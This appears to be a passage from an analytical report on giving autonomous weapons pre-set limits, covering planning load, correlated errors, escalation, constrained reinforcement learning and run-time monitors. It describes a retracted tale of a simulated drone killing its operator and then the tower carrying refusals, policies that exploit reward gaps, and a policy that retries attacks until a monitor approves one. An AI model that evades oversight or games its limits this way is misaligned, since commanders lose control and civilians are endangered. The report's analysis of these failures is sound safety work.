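The captain of an Aegis ship activates doctrine statements for one ship, but a brigade that launches 100 drones in a morning needs limits for each. Its staff may already have more targets to approve than they can properly consider. Supporters of pre-delegation see envelopes as a remedy, because officers who set the limits at 05:00 do not have to approve each shot at 08:30. Envelopes reduce the staff's work at the moment of firing but add to the work of planning, and some of the staff's work returns once the drones are in the air.

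### Human command and machine control

Writing on "mosaic warfare", a concept from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, develops the idea most fully. Mosaic warfare would replace some large crewed units with many small ones that commanders can recombine during an operation. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a DARPA-sponsored study, proposes that people command such a force while software controls it. In the study's wargames, planning worked as follows.

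1. The commander enters the tasks, with the location, timing, priority and acceptable risk of each.
2. The software works out which units it can reach by radio, and the commander chooses which of them it may use.
3. Units "bid" for tasks, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers to passengers, and the software favours those best placed and equipped.
4. The software offers three complete plans. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.

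A task order of this kind resembles an envelope, since it fixes a place and a time and leaves the details to machines. In three games set in about 2035, teams with a simple version of the software planned faster than a team that assigned conventional forces by hand. This is weak evidence, because the software teams had more people in total, the enemy followed a script, and the designers assumed that the communications and the automation would work. None of the games' five hypotheses concerned wrongful attacks.

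The players tended to accept the software's plans without much question, which Clark and colleagues attributed to the simplified game. Plans were compared by a single score that combined effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the commander's criteria. Such a score is unsafe for hard limits, because a very effective plan that overruns its time limit could outrank a less effective one that keeps to it. Software should discard every plan that breaks a limit before scoring the rest.

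### The planning that remains

Commanders still have to review the plans, and the study concedes that this puts a "natural upper limit" on how many tasks one person can manage. Someone also has to write each envelope, check the ground it covers, keep it separate from the others and update it when things change.

Suppose 100 drones go to 100 districts, each under an envelope like the one in the sample order. If a planner needs 30 minutes to study one square, the checks take 50 hours of work, or five hours for a team of ten. The drones can make at most 200 attacks in total, so approving each one as it happened would take less than seven hours of work at two minutes per decision. But those decisions might all be needed within the same half hour, while planners can spread their 50 hours of work over a night.

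To save time, staff can reasonably copy the target class and rules of engagement from one envelope to all 100 drones. They have to make a new judgement about civilians for each square, because that judgement concerns a particular piece of ground.

The envelopes still need updating after launch. If something relevant changes in each district once every ten hours on average, 100 districts produce about ten changes an hour, or one every six minutes. After four hours, about 33 of the 100 original checks no longer hold. Officers who no longer had to approve shots would instead spend the morning revising envelopes, and jamming could stop the revisions from reaching the drones.

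### How many drones one person can direct

Armed forces often advertise progress in this area by how many drones one operator can control. The Asia Society (2026) reports that on 20 January 2026 Chinese state television broadcast details of a military university's test in which one soldier could reportedly control more than 200 drones. In March, EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) reported a Chinese demonstration of a precision strike by a swarm of 96. The Pentagon began its own project in January to have one operator control a mixed fleet and has yet to announce results, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports a US statement.

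If 96 drones reach their targets within ten minutes of one another, the operator has about six seconds for each, and with 200 drones about three. Nobody can verify a target in that time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a broadcast in which the engineers behind the 96-drone swarm said the drones can "operate entirely on their own without human controls." A high ratio of drones to operators therefore shows how much the software does unaided, and the operator controls only the envelope, if there is one.

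US field trials have produced more informative figures, though with robots that were not attacking anyone. In DARPA's OFFSET programme, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating military engineering and operations. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by one of the OFFSET teams, lists four roles besides the operator: a commander, an engineer who watched the robots' condition, a field operations officer and support staff. At the time, the US military had no occupational specialty for swarm operators. In September 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced new career tracks for autonomous warfare and a dedicated command due in October 2027 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

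Sudden changes in the number of drones also strain operators. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people recruited online a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour. When the swarm grew by eight from one clip to the next, viewers were less accurate than when its size stayed constant. When it shrank by two, they reported at least as much effort as for a swarm that had stayed at the smaller size, as if the earlier load had not fully worn off. A force that moves drones between operators in mid-battle will cause such jumps, although spotting a missing dot is much easier than judging an attack, and software could do it.

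### Errors across a whole force

One sortie under the sample order carried 0.016 expected wrongful attacks. Over 100 independent sorties, in different districts or on different mornings, the expected number is 100 × 0.016 = 1.6, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 80%

Even if each of 100 commanders could fairly call the risk small, the general above them should expect a wrongful attack. To bring the overall chance of one below 10%, the risk per sortie would have to fall to about 0.001, a sixteenth of its earlier value.

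But errors by drones that run the same software are not independent. The 100 sorties meet about 80 objects that the software could confuse with a type K radar, and it has a 2% chance of misidentifying each one. At one extreme, each error would be independent of the others. At the other, there is a 2% chance that a flaw makes the software misidentify all 80, and otherwise it makes no mistakes.

| | Separate errors | One shared flaw |
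| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected wrongful attacks | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance of at least one | 80% | 2% |
| Chance of ten or more | Under 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Typical number if any occur | 1 to 3 | About 80 |

Real software lies somewhere between the two columns. The limit of two attacks per drone hardly helps with a shared flaw. If the objects turn up at random, it reduces the 80 wrongful attacks only to about 74, because few drones meet more than two such objects. The limit also permits a hundred drones to make 200 attacks in total, possibly without anyone having decided that 200 was acceptable.

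In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading company, mistakenly installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent millions of unwanted orders to the market over about 45 minutes and lost the firm some $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had lacked adequate controls to block orders that exceeded a firm-wide limit. A brigade that updates only 99 of its 100 drones runs a similar risk.

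The obvious remedy is a cap for the whole force, such as ten attacks in total until a person has reviewed the results. Good attacks count toward the cap as well as bad ones, so it will sometimes interrupt a successful operation. Enforcing the cap also requires a shared count. If each drone must get permission from a central counter before it attacks, jamming stops them all from attacking, but drones that keep separate counts can together exceed the cap.

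Launching in waves avoids the need for a link. If ten drones go first, they can make at most 20 attacks, and a shared flaw would cause about seven wrongful attacks before anyone launched the next ten. This works only if staff can find out what the first wave hit, which may require a reconnaissance flight over every site. Loading different classifiers on different drones would also limit the damage from one flaw, but each classifier would then need its own tests.

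### When envelopes conflict

A set of 100 envelopes has 4,950 pairs that might conflict. Software can find overlaps in moments by comparing stored boundaries and times, but deciding what should happen in an overlap is harder.

Suppose two neighbouring commanders' areas overlap in a strip one kilometre wide. One commander has marked a clinic in the strip as a no-attack zone, but the other does not know about it. A drone under the second commander can attack a radar beside the clinic without breaking its orders, so in practice the looser limits apply in the strip. The force needs a standing rule that the stricter limit applies wherever areas overlap, and every drone near the strip needs to store both sets of limits.

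Two drones can also attack the same target. For example, both may find the same radar at 08:10 while each still has attacks left under its own limit. If the second strike lands two minutes after the first, it may kill people who have come to help the wounded. A munition that homes in on radar signals would probably break off, because a destroyed radar stops transmitting. One that recognises rocket launchers by their shape might still attack, because a wreck can match that shape. Drones can signal by radio which target they have taken, but where commanders expect jamming, it is safer to assign each drone a separate area or hour.

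Reassignment in flight is the most awkward case, and mosaic warfare depends on it. Clark and colleagues propose that each unit answer to whichever commander can communicate with it, so jamming could change a drone's commander halfway through a mission. They recognise part of the problem and recommend keeping related tasks under one commander, because separate commanders may set "competing or inconsistent priorities".

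Suppose the first commander forbids attacks within 500 metres of any building and the second allows them as close as 100 metres. If the drone adopts the new rules, an unintended handover has loosened its limits. If it obeys both sets, it stays safe but may have no permitted targets. Obeying both is the better default until the second commander has accepted a complete new envelope, including the area, because the first commander checked only the old square for civilians.

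### Two forces that follow their orders

A common superior can settle conflicts within one force, but opposing forces have no such superior, and their envelopes can interact in ways that neither side planned.

On a hypothetical tense border before any war, one side's drones are authorized to destroy any radar that locks on to them. The other side's air defences are authorized to lock on to any drone within 30 kilometres, and to fire at the drone's launch site if they lose a radar. A drone drifts within range, a radar locks on, the drone destroys it, and missiles hit the launch site. This could all take a few minutes. Every system stayed within its authorized limits, yet the two governments are at war over a sequence that neither chose. The fault lies in rules that treat the other side's automatic reaction as a hostile decision.

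Restraint may not stop such a sequence. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird argues that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opening might respond to a deliberate lull by attacking.

Laird also contributed to RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which reports a wargame on this subject. The players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all of them had large numbers of autonomous systems, and they could choose how much autonomy to allow. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, summarises the moves:

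- The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system.
- The United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
- On its AI's advice, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
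- China turned to submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting the submarines.
- The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
- China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended with the Americans considering an attack on Chinese carriers.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines will probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. Players in the wargame used autonomy settings to signal resolve, which is a worrying reason to take people out of a decision. The report found escalation less likely when people decide and machines fight than when those roles are reversed. The American and Japanese side came closer to the first arrangement, which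 left the initiative with China.

The published moves show misunderstanding more clearly than speed. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that software had designed, and China may have thought that sinking uncrewed vessels was a minor step because nobody died. Sinking the submarine, the decisive step, looks like a considered human choice. This was only one game, and RAND calls the work exploratory. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that other players might have acted differently. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports on a crisis game with AI players, argues that the causes of such escalation are still unknown and need research. RAND's game helps identify ways escalation might happen but is a poor guide to how likely it is.

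### Would trading halts work in war?

Some analysts fear "flash wars", a term that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses. The term recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged as automated traders following their own rules sold into a falling market. The plunge and most of the recovery took about half an hour. A five-second pause in trading on one futures exchange helped stop the fall. US regulators then extended the use of automatic halts, which suspend trading when prices move too far too fast.

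The comparison with automated trading describes the danger well, since in both cases rules that are harmless alone can amplify one another's effects. It is much less useful for finding remedies. An exchange can stop all buyers and sellers at the same instant, so a halt puts nobody at a disadvantage. No institution can stop two armies at once, and a side that pauses alone may lose its forces. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, but nobody can reverse the sinking of a submarine.

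A force's drones could still automatically revert to human approval after a set number of attacks in ten minutes. This limit would also halt them if a shared software flaw caused a burst of attacks. Commanders will accept it most readily where a pause does little harm, as in a hunt for radars before a raid, and least readily for a ship under missile attack.

Rivals could also agree to avoid the triggers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. A similar agreement might bar air defences from locking on to drones outside a stated zone, which would have prevented the exchange on the imaginary border. The two sides would not need a common referee during a crisis, but each would have to trust that the other had loaded the agreed rule into its weapons.

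## Whether trained control policies respect hard limits

A learned control policy is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers that turns sensor readings into commands such as "turn left" or "fire". Engineers can add a rule to hand-written software as a line of code, much as an Aegis crew types in a doctrine statement, but they can't do this with a learned policy because its behaviour comes from training. Developers who want it to stay inside a 10 km square have to train it to do so and then test whether the training worked.

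### How a policy learns

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes as learning a sequence of decisions by trial and error. In a simulator, the policy takes an action, and the software returns the new situation and a reward, a number that is positive for good results and negative for bad ones. Over many simulated missions, the training software adjusts the network towards actions that lead to a high total reward. In a real mission, the weapon receives no reward and repeats the behaviour that earned high rewards in training.

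The easiest way to teach a limit is to subtract points for crossing it. Suppose that destroying a type K radar earns 100 points and attacking outside the square loses 50. Destroying a type K radar 300 metres outside the square then earns 50 points overall, so training favours the attack because the reward outweighs the penalty.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 points stops deliberate breaches but not attacks that risk a breach. If a radar near the boundary has a 5% chance of being outside it, the expected penalty for attacking is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points, which is less than the 100-point reward. In general, attacking raises the expected score whenever the chance of a breach is below the reward divided by the penalty, which is 10% here.

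To bring that down to one in 1,000, developers would need a penalty of 100,000 points. But if every flight has a 0.2% chance of accidentally crossing the boundary, a flight loses an average of 200 points to accidental crossings and earns at most 100 per radar. With only one radar to find, the best-scoring policy never takes off. Developers can search for a penalty between these extremes, but at any penalty they choose, the policy still trades the limit off against success.

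### Limiting the average number of breaches

Most research on safe reinforcement learning therefore keeps breaches out of the reward and counts them as a separate "cost". The training problem becomes:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

If each breach counts as 1, then d is the average number of breaches allowed per mission. This is still much weaker than a hard limit. With d = 0.1, a policy that breaches its limits once every ten missions satisfies the constraint, and a force that flies 100 missions with it should expect ten breaches. A policy that commits no breaches in 99 missions and ten in the hundredth also satisfies the constraint.

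Many versions also discount later costs, as they do later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one decision per second, a breach five minutes into the mission counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Two such breaches in every mission would satisfy d = 0.1.

Setting d to zero removes both problems. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if breaches have no chance of happening. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that d should be zero wherever a violation would be catastrophic, and that a positive d suits things like battery use, where some cost is acceptable. However, it is difficult to train a policy that meets a limit of zero.

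### What the training methods guarantee

The most common approach adjusts the penalty during training. Its algorithm maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is the weight on breaches. After each batch of simulated missions, the software raises λ if the average cost was above d and lowers it if the cost was below. Nobody has to guess the right penalty, but the policy tends to swing back and forth across the limit while λ adjusts. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such oscillations near the limit kept most of the algorithms it tested from settling on a consistently safe policy. At best, this approach controls the average once training has settled. With d = 0 it works badly, because the cost can never fall below the limit and λ can only rise.

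*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam and colleagues, 2017) presents constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the policy within the limit throughout training. CPO changes the policy in small steps, choosing only from changes predicted to keep the average cost within d. If the policy is already over the limit, CPO disregards the reward and takes the step that cuts the cost most. Achiam and colleagues proved that an idealised version improves the reward and satisfies the constraint at every step. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains that an exact version would require the cost of policies that have not yet been tried. The working algorithm therefore uses approximations and satisfies the constraint only approximately.

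CPO can also make a policy too cautious. If a policy often crosses the boundary early in training while hunting near the eastern edge of the square, the quickest way to reduce breaches is to avoid that edge altogether, so the policy may never learn to hunt there safely. Wagner and colleagues proved that CPO can get stuck in this way. Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each training step to achieve only a fixed share (75% in their experiments) of the largest available reduction in breaches, which leaves room to improve at the task. They proved that it eliminates breaches if a policy with no breaches exists, but the proof assumes idealised steps and a finite number of possible situations, and neither assumption holds for a real flight.

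Other methods target rare or worst cases, for example by limiting the average number of breaches in the worst few per cent of missions. Suppose 95 missions in 100 have no breach and five have two breaches each. The overall average is 0.1, which satisfies d = 0.1, but the worst 5% average two breaches, so the policy fails when the same limit applies to them. This method catches rare disasters that an overall average hides, but developers must estimate the worst cases from the few bad missions that occur in simulation.

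*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead turns each violation into a chance that the mission ends and the remaining reward is lost. That is still a penalty, and it could be small near the end of a mission, when little reward remains. Another method, Sauté, shows the policy how much of its safety allowance is left, much as the sample order counts the attacks already begun. It is meant to produce policies that are "almost surely safe", which in mathematics means that the probability of a violation is zero.

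For a weapon, breaches during training matter little if the training takes place in a simulator. Developers who train on real aircraft can add a filter that blocks unsafe actions, which can greatly reduce or even eliminate violations, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). The finished policy's behavior matters most for pre-delegation.

### Benchmark results

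In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that became the standard test for these methods. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its basic form, in which a simple robot must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. A successor, Safety Gymnasium, followed in 2023. Researchers using it commonly set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode (one complete attempt at a task).

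In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a much faster benchmark and tested seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They counted a policy as safe if its average penalty stayed below 25. In tasks that add one penalty point for each time step outside the permitted area, a policy could average 24 such steps per episode and still count as safe.

| Method | Share of tasks with average cost below 25 | Tasks (of 24) with the best reward among safe policies |
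| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety method | 12% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| Adjustable penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) | 96% | 2 |
| Sauté | 25% | 1 |
| FOCOPS, which limits each step much as CPO does | 83% | 6 |

The adjustable penalty was the most reliable method, but the policies it produced seldom did the task well. Sauté mostly behaved like training without a safety method, despite its aim.

The benchmark also shows that training can teach a policy to stay within a boundary. In one task the robot had to circle a point at a set distance, and on the hardest level that circle lay outside the permitted area. The policy that Tomilin and colleagues trained without a safety method stayed outside for the whole episode. A policy trained with CRPO, a method that switches to reducing violations whenever its estimate of them is too high, kept to a tighter circle inside the boundary and briefly touched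 one hazard. In another task, the CRPO policy avoided most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for the unconstrained policy.

Those policies received accurate readings of their position and surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues used camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even without a cost limit. On the other three, rewards fell and the policies had more trouble staying within the limit.

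Wagner and colleagues set a stricter test on Safety Gymnasium. They trained every method with a limit of zero and measured the share of episodes without a violation. The last column shows the average reward, with any episode that had a violation counted as zero.

| Method | Clean episodes, speed limit (Hopper Velocity) | Clean episodes, avoiding hazards (Point Goal) | Reward on Point Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
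| Adjustable penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) | 58% | 47% | 1.3 |
| CPO | 100% | 86% | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 100% | 68% | 1.6 |

CPO's policies kept a speed limit almost perfectly and still managed the task. Among hazards, they broke the limit in one in seven episodes and did worse at the task than a robot standing still would have. SB-TRPO's policies did useful work but broke the limit in about one in three episodes. No method was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend combining even their own method with safeguards that operate after training.

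PPO-Lagrangian looks excellent in the first table and poor in the second, but the tables use different tasks and different standards. An average cost of 24 passes the first test, while a single violation fails an episode in the second. A buyer who reads that a controller "satisfies its safety constraint" therefore needs to know the limit d.

The results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting points. PPO-Lagrangian's 58% on the speed task is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so some runs probably produced policies that were nearly always clean, while others produced policies that rarely were. Evidence about a training method therefore can't replace testing the specific network used in the weapon.

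None of these percentages predicts a weapon's breach rate. The tasks place many hazards close to the robot, whereas a munition in a 10 km square may spend most of its flight far from any boundary. But the simulated robots face no enemy, and nobody moves the hazards to trick them.

### The head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

The best-known military test of reinforcement learning is AlphaDogfight, a DARPA competition in simulated air combat that ended in August 2020. The winning policy, from Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it won by flying straight at its opponents while firing its gun, and sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. The Center also reported that pilots in training must stay 500 feet apart and may not directly face off.

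The rules largely confirm this. A training instruction the U.S. Air Force (2020) issued six weeks before the final set a minimum distance of 500 feet in ordinary daytime air combat training. It also required pilots to stop any gun attack within 9,000 feet if they were more than 135 degrees from the target's tail (180 degrees is head-on). The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a training manual, prohibits head-on gun attacks outright. However, the claim about facing off is too broad. The Air Force rules allowed aircraft to approach each other head-on if they turned aside in time, and allowed simulated head-on missile shots from farther away.

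Heron's policy had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024), so it did not break a limit it had learned. Those rules are for peacetime practice, and a pilot might also accept more risk in a real fight, though flying through an enemy's debris can destroy an engine. The case is instead good evidence that training exploits whatever the developers leave out. The policy had only its reward and the simulator's physics to learn from, without the years of habits that the pilot brought into the simulator. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the competition, warn that rewards designed to guide learning often encourage unintended behaviour.

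### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA then put trained policies into the X-62A, a modified F-16. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, followed by mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. This time the developers trained and tested the policies for compliance with combat training rules, weapon zones and clear lines of fire, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The programme reported no violations of the training rules. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

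This is the strongest public evidence that a trained policy can respect military limits in a real aircraft, but it has three qualifications. First, the aircraft carried "safety trips", software that kept it within permitted flight conditions and helped it avoid collisions. The public accounts do not say how often these intervened, so the clean record can't be credited to the policy alone. Second, the two aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, so the dogfights barely tested a 500-foot limit. Third, by May 2024 the X-62A had made only about two dozen more flights like the first dogfight, according to Fortune (2024).

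The commandant of the Air Force's test pilot school said in the programme's 2024 video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned policies for systems critical to flight, because people cannot fully understand or verify those policies.

### The drone that attacked its operator

A more alarming story spread in 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone trained in simulation to destroy air-defence missiles. He said that an operator sometimes refused it permission to attack, and that the drone killed the operator because it "got its points by killing that threat" (quoted in Verdict). According to Hamilton, after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

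None of this happened, even in simulation. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, but the story is therefore not evidence of how trained weapons behave.

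The story is a sound illustration of how penalties can fail. Its imagined developers rewarded the drone for every missile site it destroyed, whether or not the operator had approved the attack. They then penalised it for killing the operator, but it could still get around a refusal by cutting the link. If only approved attacks had earned points, the drone would have gained nothing from either action. But that remedy is obvious only because the story has already revealed the flaw, whereas real developers have to find such flaws before the policy exploits them.

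### What clean tests can prove

The 3/n rule for testing classifiers also applies to a finished policy, with each independent mission as one trial. The rule follows from the chance of completing n missions without a breach, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true breach rate is p. For example, a policy with a 1% breach rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 300 missions without a breach.

| Clean missions | Upper bound on the breach rate (95% confidence) | Breaches that 1,000 missions could still bring |
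| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 13% | About 130 |
| 50 | 6% | About 60 |
| 300 | 1% | About 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1 |

The first row applies to the X-62A's 21 test flights, if each flight counts as one trial. The second applies to the benchmark's speed task, where each training run's score covers 50 episodes, so a perfect score is still consistent with a breach rate of 6%.

At four hours each, 3,000 missions would take 12,000 hours of flying. Simulators can run that many missions quickly, but the bound then applies only to the simulator. Early simulations for the X-62A did not include the aircraft's structural limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Without those limits, simulated dogfights could not show whether a policy would overload the airframe, however many were run. Developers added the limits before live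 flights.

Choosing the policy with the best test results also biases its measured breach rate downward. If developers train 20 policies, each with a true breach rate of 1%, and give each one 300 trials, the chance that at least one records no breaches is about 63%. Developers who field that policy and quote its record will claim a rate below 1% for a policy no better than the others. They need to test the chosen policy again on new missions.

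Even a properly measured rate applies only to the policy testers flew and the mix of conditions they flew it in. Three common changes invalidate it.

Violation rates measured in randomly drawn test missions can understate the risk from an adaptive enemy. A policy might cross its boundary only when a radar just outside the square switches on during a dive, which happens in one test mission in 1,000. The measured rate of 0.1% would be accurate for the tests, but an enemy who discovered the weakness could create the same situation every day.

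A policy that rarely breaches its limits in testing may breach them more often when the mix of terrain changes. Suppose that 5% of test missions take place in mountain valleys, and that the policy breaches its limits in 10% of those and never elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.5%, and testers have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no breach in 300 trials. A commander who then sends the weapon only into valleys should expect a breach in about one mission in ten. The network may also misread terrain unlike any in its training, as image classifiers do with unfamiliar images.

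Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so an update meant to improve evasion may also change what the weapon does near a boundary. The count of clean missions therefore has to restart after each update. Engineers reprogrammed the policies almost daily during the X-62A tests, so the 21 flights did not test one unchanged policy, and the 13% bound is optimistic. A force that wants to update its weapons every night, as the war in Ukraine might encourage, cannot also fly 3,000 real missions with each version. It could repeat a large set of simulated tests after every update and save real flights for major changes, but most of its evidence would then come from the simulator.

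### Are tired people any better?

People also break limits that they know well and have every reason to respect. Colonel James Valpiani, the test pilot school's commandant, pointed to dozens of midair collisions among F-16 and F/A-18 crews over the last few decades. A trained policy does not get tired on a long patrol, and developers can test it in the same dangerous situation 10,000 times before anyone relies on it, which they cannot do with a pilot.

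This argument is persuasive for limits that sensors measure well, such as height, distance and time. In conditions that testers have covered thoroughly, a good policy could well stay within such limits more reliably than an exhausted crew. The X-62A flights are consistent with this, though the published accounts don't include a breach rate for human pilots in the same fights.

Consistency is less of an advantage once conditions change. A pilot who knows why a limit exists can apply it in a situation no instructor foresaw, whereas a policy has only the behaviour it learned in training. Drones with the same network also share its flaws, while pilots make different mistakes from one another.

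Valpiani also mentioned the F-16's automatic collision-avoidance system, which has saved several lives by taking control when a pilot is about to crash. Its record shows that a machine can enforce a limit better than a person under stress. But the system is a separate program that overrides whoever is flying, so its record supports placing a limit outside the controller more than it supports trusting a network to have learned the limit.

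## Monitors that enforce limits from outside the policy

Because nobody can yet certify a learned policy, engineers often enforce limits with a separate, much simpler program called a run-time monitor. The policy proposes an action, such as a turn or an attack, and the monitor checks whether it would break a limit. If not, the action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the monitor alters it or hands control to a backup. Arkin's ethical governor works the same way but applies legal rules instead of flight limits.

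Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor does not depend on how the controller works. A force can therefore retrain its policy every night without verifying the monitor again. A change to the airframe or payload would still require a new check, because the monitor relies on a model of how the aircraft flies. The monitor also doesn't make a bad policy acceptable. If a policy repeatedly commands the aircraft past its limits, the backup will control much of the flight, and each such command is another chance for the monitor to fail.

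### Simplex

The oldest version of this design is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Simplex pairs an advanced, unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers have certified to keep the system within a safe region. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a switching rule in which the monitor predicts the system's state one time step ahead. The proposed action goes through if that state is safe; otherwise, the backup acts.

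A state is safe only if the backup could still keep the system within its limits from there. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. For the drone in the sample order, the monitor can simulate the backup turn several times a second and intervene just before the turn would be too late to keep the drone inside the square.

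Designers must also decide when the policy gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, control can switch rapidly between the policy and the backup at the boundary, which wears out the actuators. A "latched" monitor keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met.

Latching is even more useful for attack decisions. If a monitor refuses an attack because the target doesn't look enough like a type K radar, the policy can circle and propose the same attack from other angles until the monitor approves one. A latched refusal would rule out that object for the rest of the mission.

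*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has several backup controllers and determines during operation which of them can recover from the current situation. On mobile robots, it kept an imitation-learned controller safe even when the researchers injected faults. But a wheeled robot can usually stop, so its backup is much easier to design than an aircraft's.

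### Shields built from logical rules

Some limits concern the order of events. Engineers can write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements containing words such as "never", "until" and "after". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed how software can turn such statements into a "shield" that blocks any action leading to a violation.

Three rules for the sample order might be "never begin a third attack", "never attack after starting the return flight" and "never let an attack continue past 10:00". To enforce the last rule, the shield has to predict whether an attack could finish in time and, if not, block it before it begins.

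In the experiments, shielded policies did at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback of shielding is that it requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Someone can build that model in an afternoon for a clock and a counter, but nobody has one for a road full of people.

Most monitors for vehicles check for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends monitoring to whether the vehicle can still complete its mission after a command, while avoiding restricted regions and staying within its remaining budget. An armed drone needs the same check to keep its fallback available. If its recovery point is 40 kilometres away and it flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it must stop searching with at least 24 minutes of fuel left to get there.

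### The barrier condition

A control barrier function handles limits on continuous quantities such as position and height. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the aircraft's state x that is at least 0 inside the limit and negative outside it. The monitor then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. h may fall quickly far inside the limit, only slowly near it, and not at all at h = 0. The usual filter picks the command closest to the policy's proposal among those that pass, so its corrections are smoother than an abrupt switch to a backup.

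Suppose h is the distance to the boundary and an aircraft flies straight at it at 50 metres per second, so that dh/dt = −50. With α = 0.1 per second, the condition holds until the aircraft is 500 metres away. The maximum permitted approach speed then falls to 40 metres per second at 400 metres, 10 at 100 metres, and zero at the boundary.

A quadcopter can meet this condition by braking because it can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft falls if it flies too slowly. If its minimum speed is 30 metres per second, braking alone cannot satisfy the condition within 300 metres of the boundary. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem in simulation. One filter could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but could not make it roll, so it could not turn the aircraft. It commanded the aircraft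 to stop in mid-air in front of the boundary, which satisfied the formula but was physically impossible. When the rate of turn was included in h, the simulated aircraft banked and flew along the boundary.

### When the turn must start

The radius of a level turn is

R = v² / (g × tan φ)

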